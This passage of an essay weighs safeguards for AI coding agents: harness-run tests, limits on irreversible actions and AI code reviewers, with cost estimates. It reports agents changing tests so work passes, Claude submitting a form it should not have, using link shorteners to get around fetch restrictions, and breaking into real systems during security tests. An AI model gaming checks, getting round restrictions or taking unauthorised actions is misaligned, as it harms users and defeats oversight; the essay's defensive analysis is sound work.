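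*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In it, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the failure they targeted. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

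These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, whereas shaping a model's character is a much vaguer goal. Each training run took about half an hour on a single chip, so it is unclear whether the methods would work as well on the models behind commercial agents. But the results give makers a reason to measure how often an agent guesses when it should ask, and then to train against that specifically.

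As well as training the model, makers could have the harness require a short list of assumptions before a large task, such as "In short months, I will use the last day". A user who knows the contract could correct that in seconds. But the list won't include any assumption the model doesn't identify as one.

### Running the tests: the harness

A test run takes little of the user's time, because the agent can do it while the user does something else. Suppose it takes ten seconds of the user's attention, and the tests catch only 30% of errors. If errors occur in 5% of tasks and each one would take up just 20 minutes of the user's time, running the tests saves an average of 18 seconds per task, more than the ten it takes. This is a good case for making test runs a default, at least in projects with tests that run quickly and don't fail at random.

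The harness is the right place for this safeguard because a program can check whether the tests ran after the last edit without having to understand the task, and the check stays reliable in a long session. Most of the tools already encourage the model to run tests. The harness would ensure that they run, as Hermes does with its check before the agent stops.

I would have the harness run the project's existing tests from a copy the agent can't edit and show the user the result directly. If the tests fail, the agent should get a few more attempts and then report any remaining failure. An agent that can't finish until everything passes has a reason to change the tests, as it did in the billing example.

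The user still has to supply the right answers, such as the twelve invoice dates. Listing the tests that ran, instead of only reporting that they passed, might also reduce the false confidence people get from an incomplete set of tests.

### Stopping what nobody can undo: the harness and the service

Damage that is hard to reverse appeared in about one in 1,900 of the published work sessions described earlier. If each case sets the user back a week of work, or 2,400 minutes, the average loss is 1.3 minutes per session. A limit that prevents 90% of the damage would save 1.1 minutes per session. Approval prompts that work as badly as in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would save about ten seconds. Reading one prompt takes about that long, so the prompts save time overall only if a session has no more than about one of them.

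The 1.1 minutes is an average, and the worst case, which the billing firm could face, matters more. I would therefore enforce these limits by default, even for users who rarely need them. Relying on the model's training is also least adequate here, because a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time will still make some mistakes in millions of sessions, and nobody can correct these mistakes afterwards.

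Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic reports that this and the other cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but a form can't be recalled once it is submitted. A harness that let the agent fill in forms but required a person to submit them would have prevented this, regardless of what the model had concluded about the task.

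Limits can fail too. In the same report, Anthropic describes Claude using link shorteners to get around restrictions in its web-fetching tool. The restrictions presumably applied to the address Claude requested, not the page it reached. As with the PocketOS token, a limit is most dependable when the service receiving the request enforces it.

Even so, limits can't replace good judgement in the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses two sets of incidents from security tests that deliberately ran models without their usual safeguards against hacking. In the first, Claude models broke into real computer systems after a mistake in the test environment left them connected to the internet. Closing that connection would have prevented the break-ins. In the second, the testers gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it took a series of unauthorised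 actions there.

Limiting access can't help much when the task requires the same access that makes harm possible. Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It has to fix both its security and the models. Ordinary users can't retrain the model, but they can restrict an access token right away, so they should start there.

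Some users need to delete a database, so users should be able to lift most of these limits, but the agent should not be able to lift them itself. Any permission a user grants should expire when the task ends.

### Calling a second reviewer: the user or the team

An AI reviewer costs little to run, so false alarms are the main expense. The most accurate reviewer that Shen and colleagues tested caught 55% of the faulty patches, rejected 6% of the correct ones and cost 12 cents per review. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and each false alarm takes up ten minutes of a developer's time, at $60 an hour. False alarms then cost an average of 57 cents per change, on top of the 12-cent fee. At those rates, the reviewer saves money if an error that gets through costs more than about $25, or 25 minutes of the developer's time.

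Most errors in code that other people depend on probably cost more than that. Errors in a prototype often don't, so the same person may want a reviewer for one task and not for another.

The maker can't know this, so the decision belongs to the user, or to the team if several people share the code. To make review easy, the harness should start the reviewer in a fresh session, give it the diff and the relevant rules, and save the team's choice. A reasonable default would be to review changes before they enter shared code and skip experiments. A team with a very careful human reviewer might still turn off AI review, since it would catch fewer additional errors and its false alarms would take just as much time to check.

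Users also need to know what the reviewer misses. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that makers tell developers early about an agent's defaults and constraints. For a reviewer, that could mean publishing how many planted errors it finds in code like the user's. A team could then put its own numbers into the formula instead of turning the reviewer on because other teams have one.
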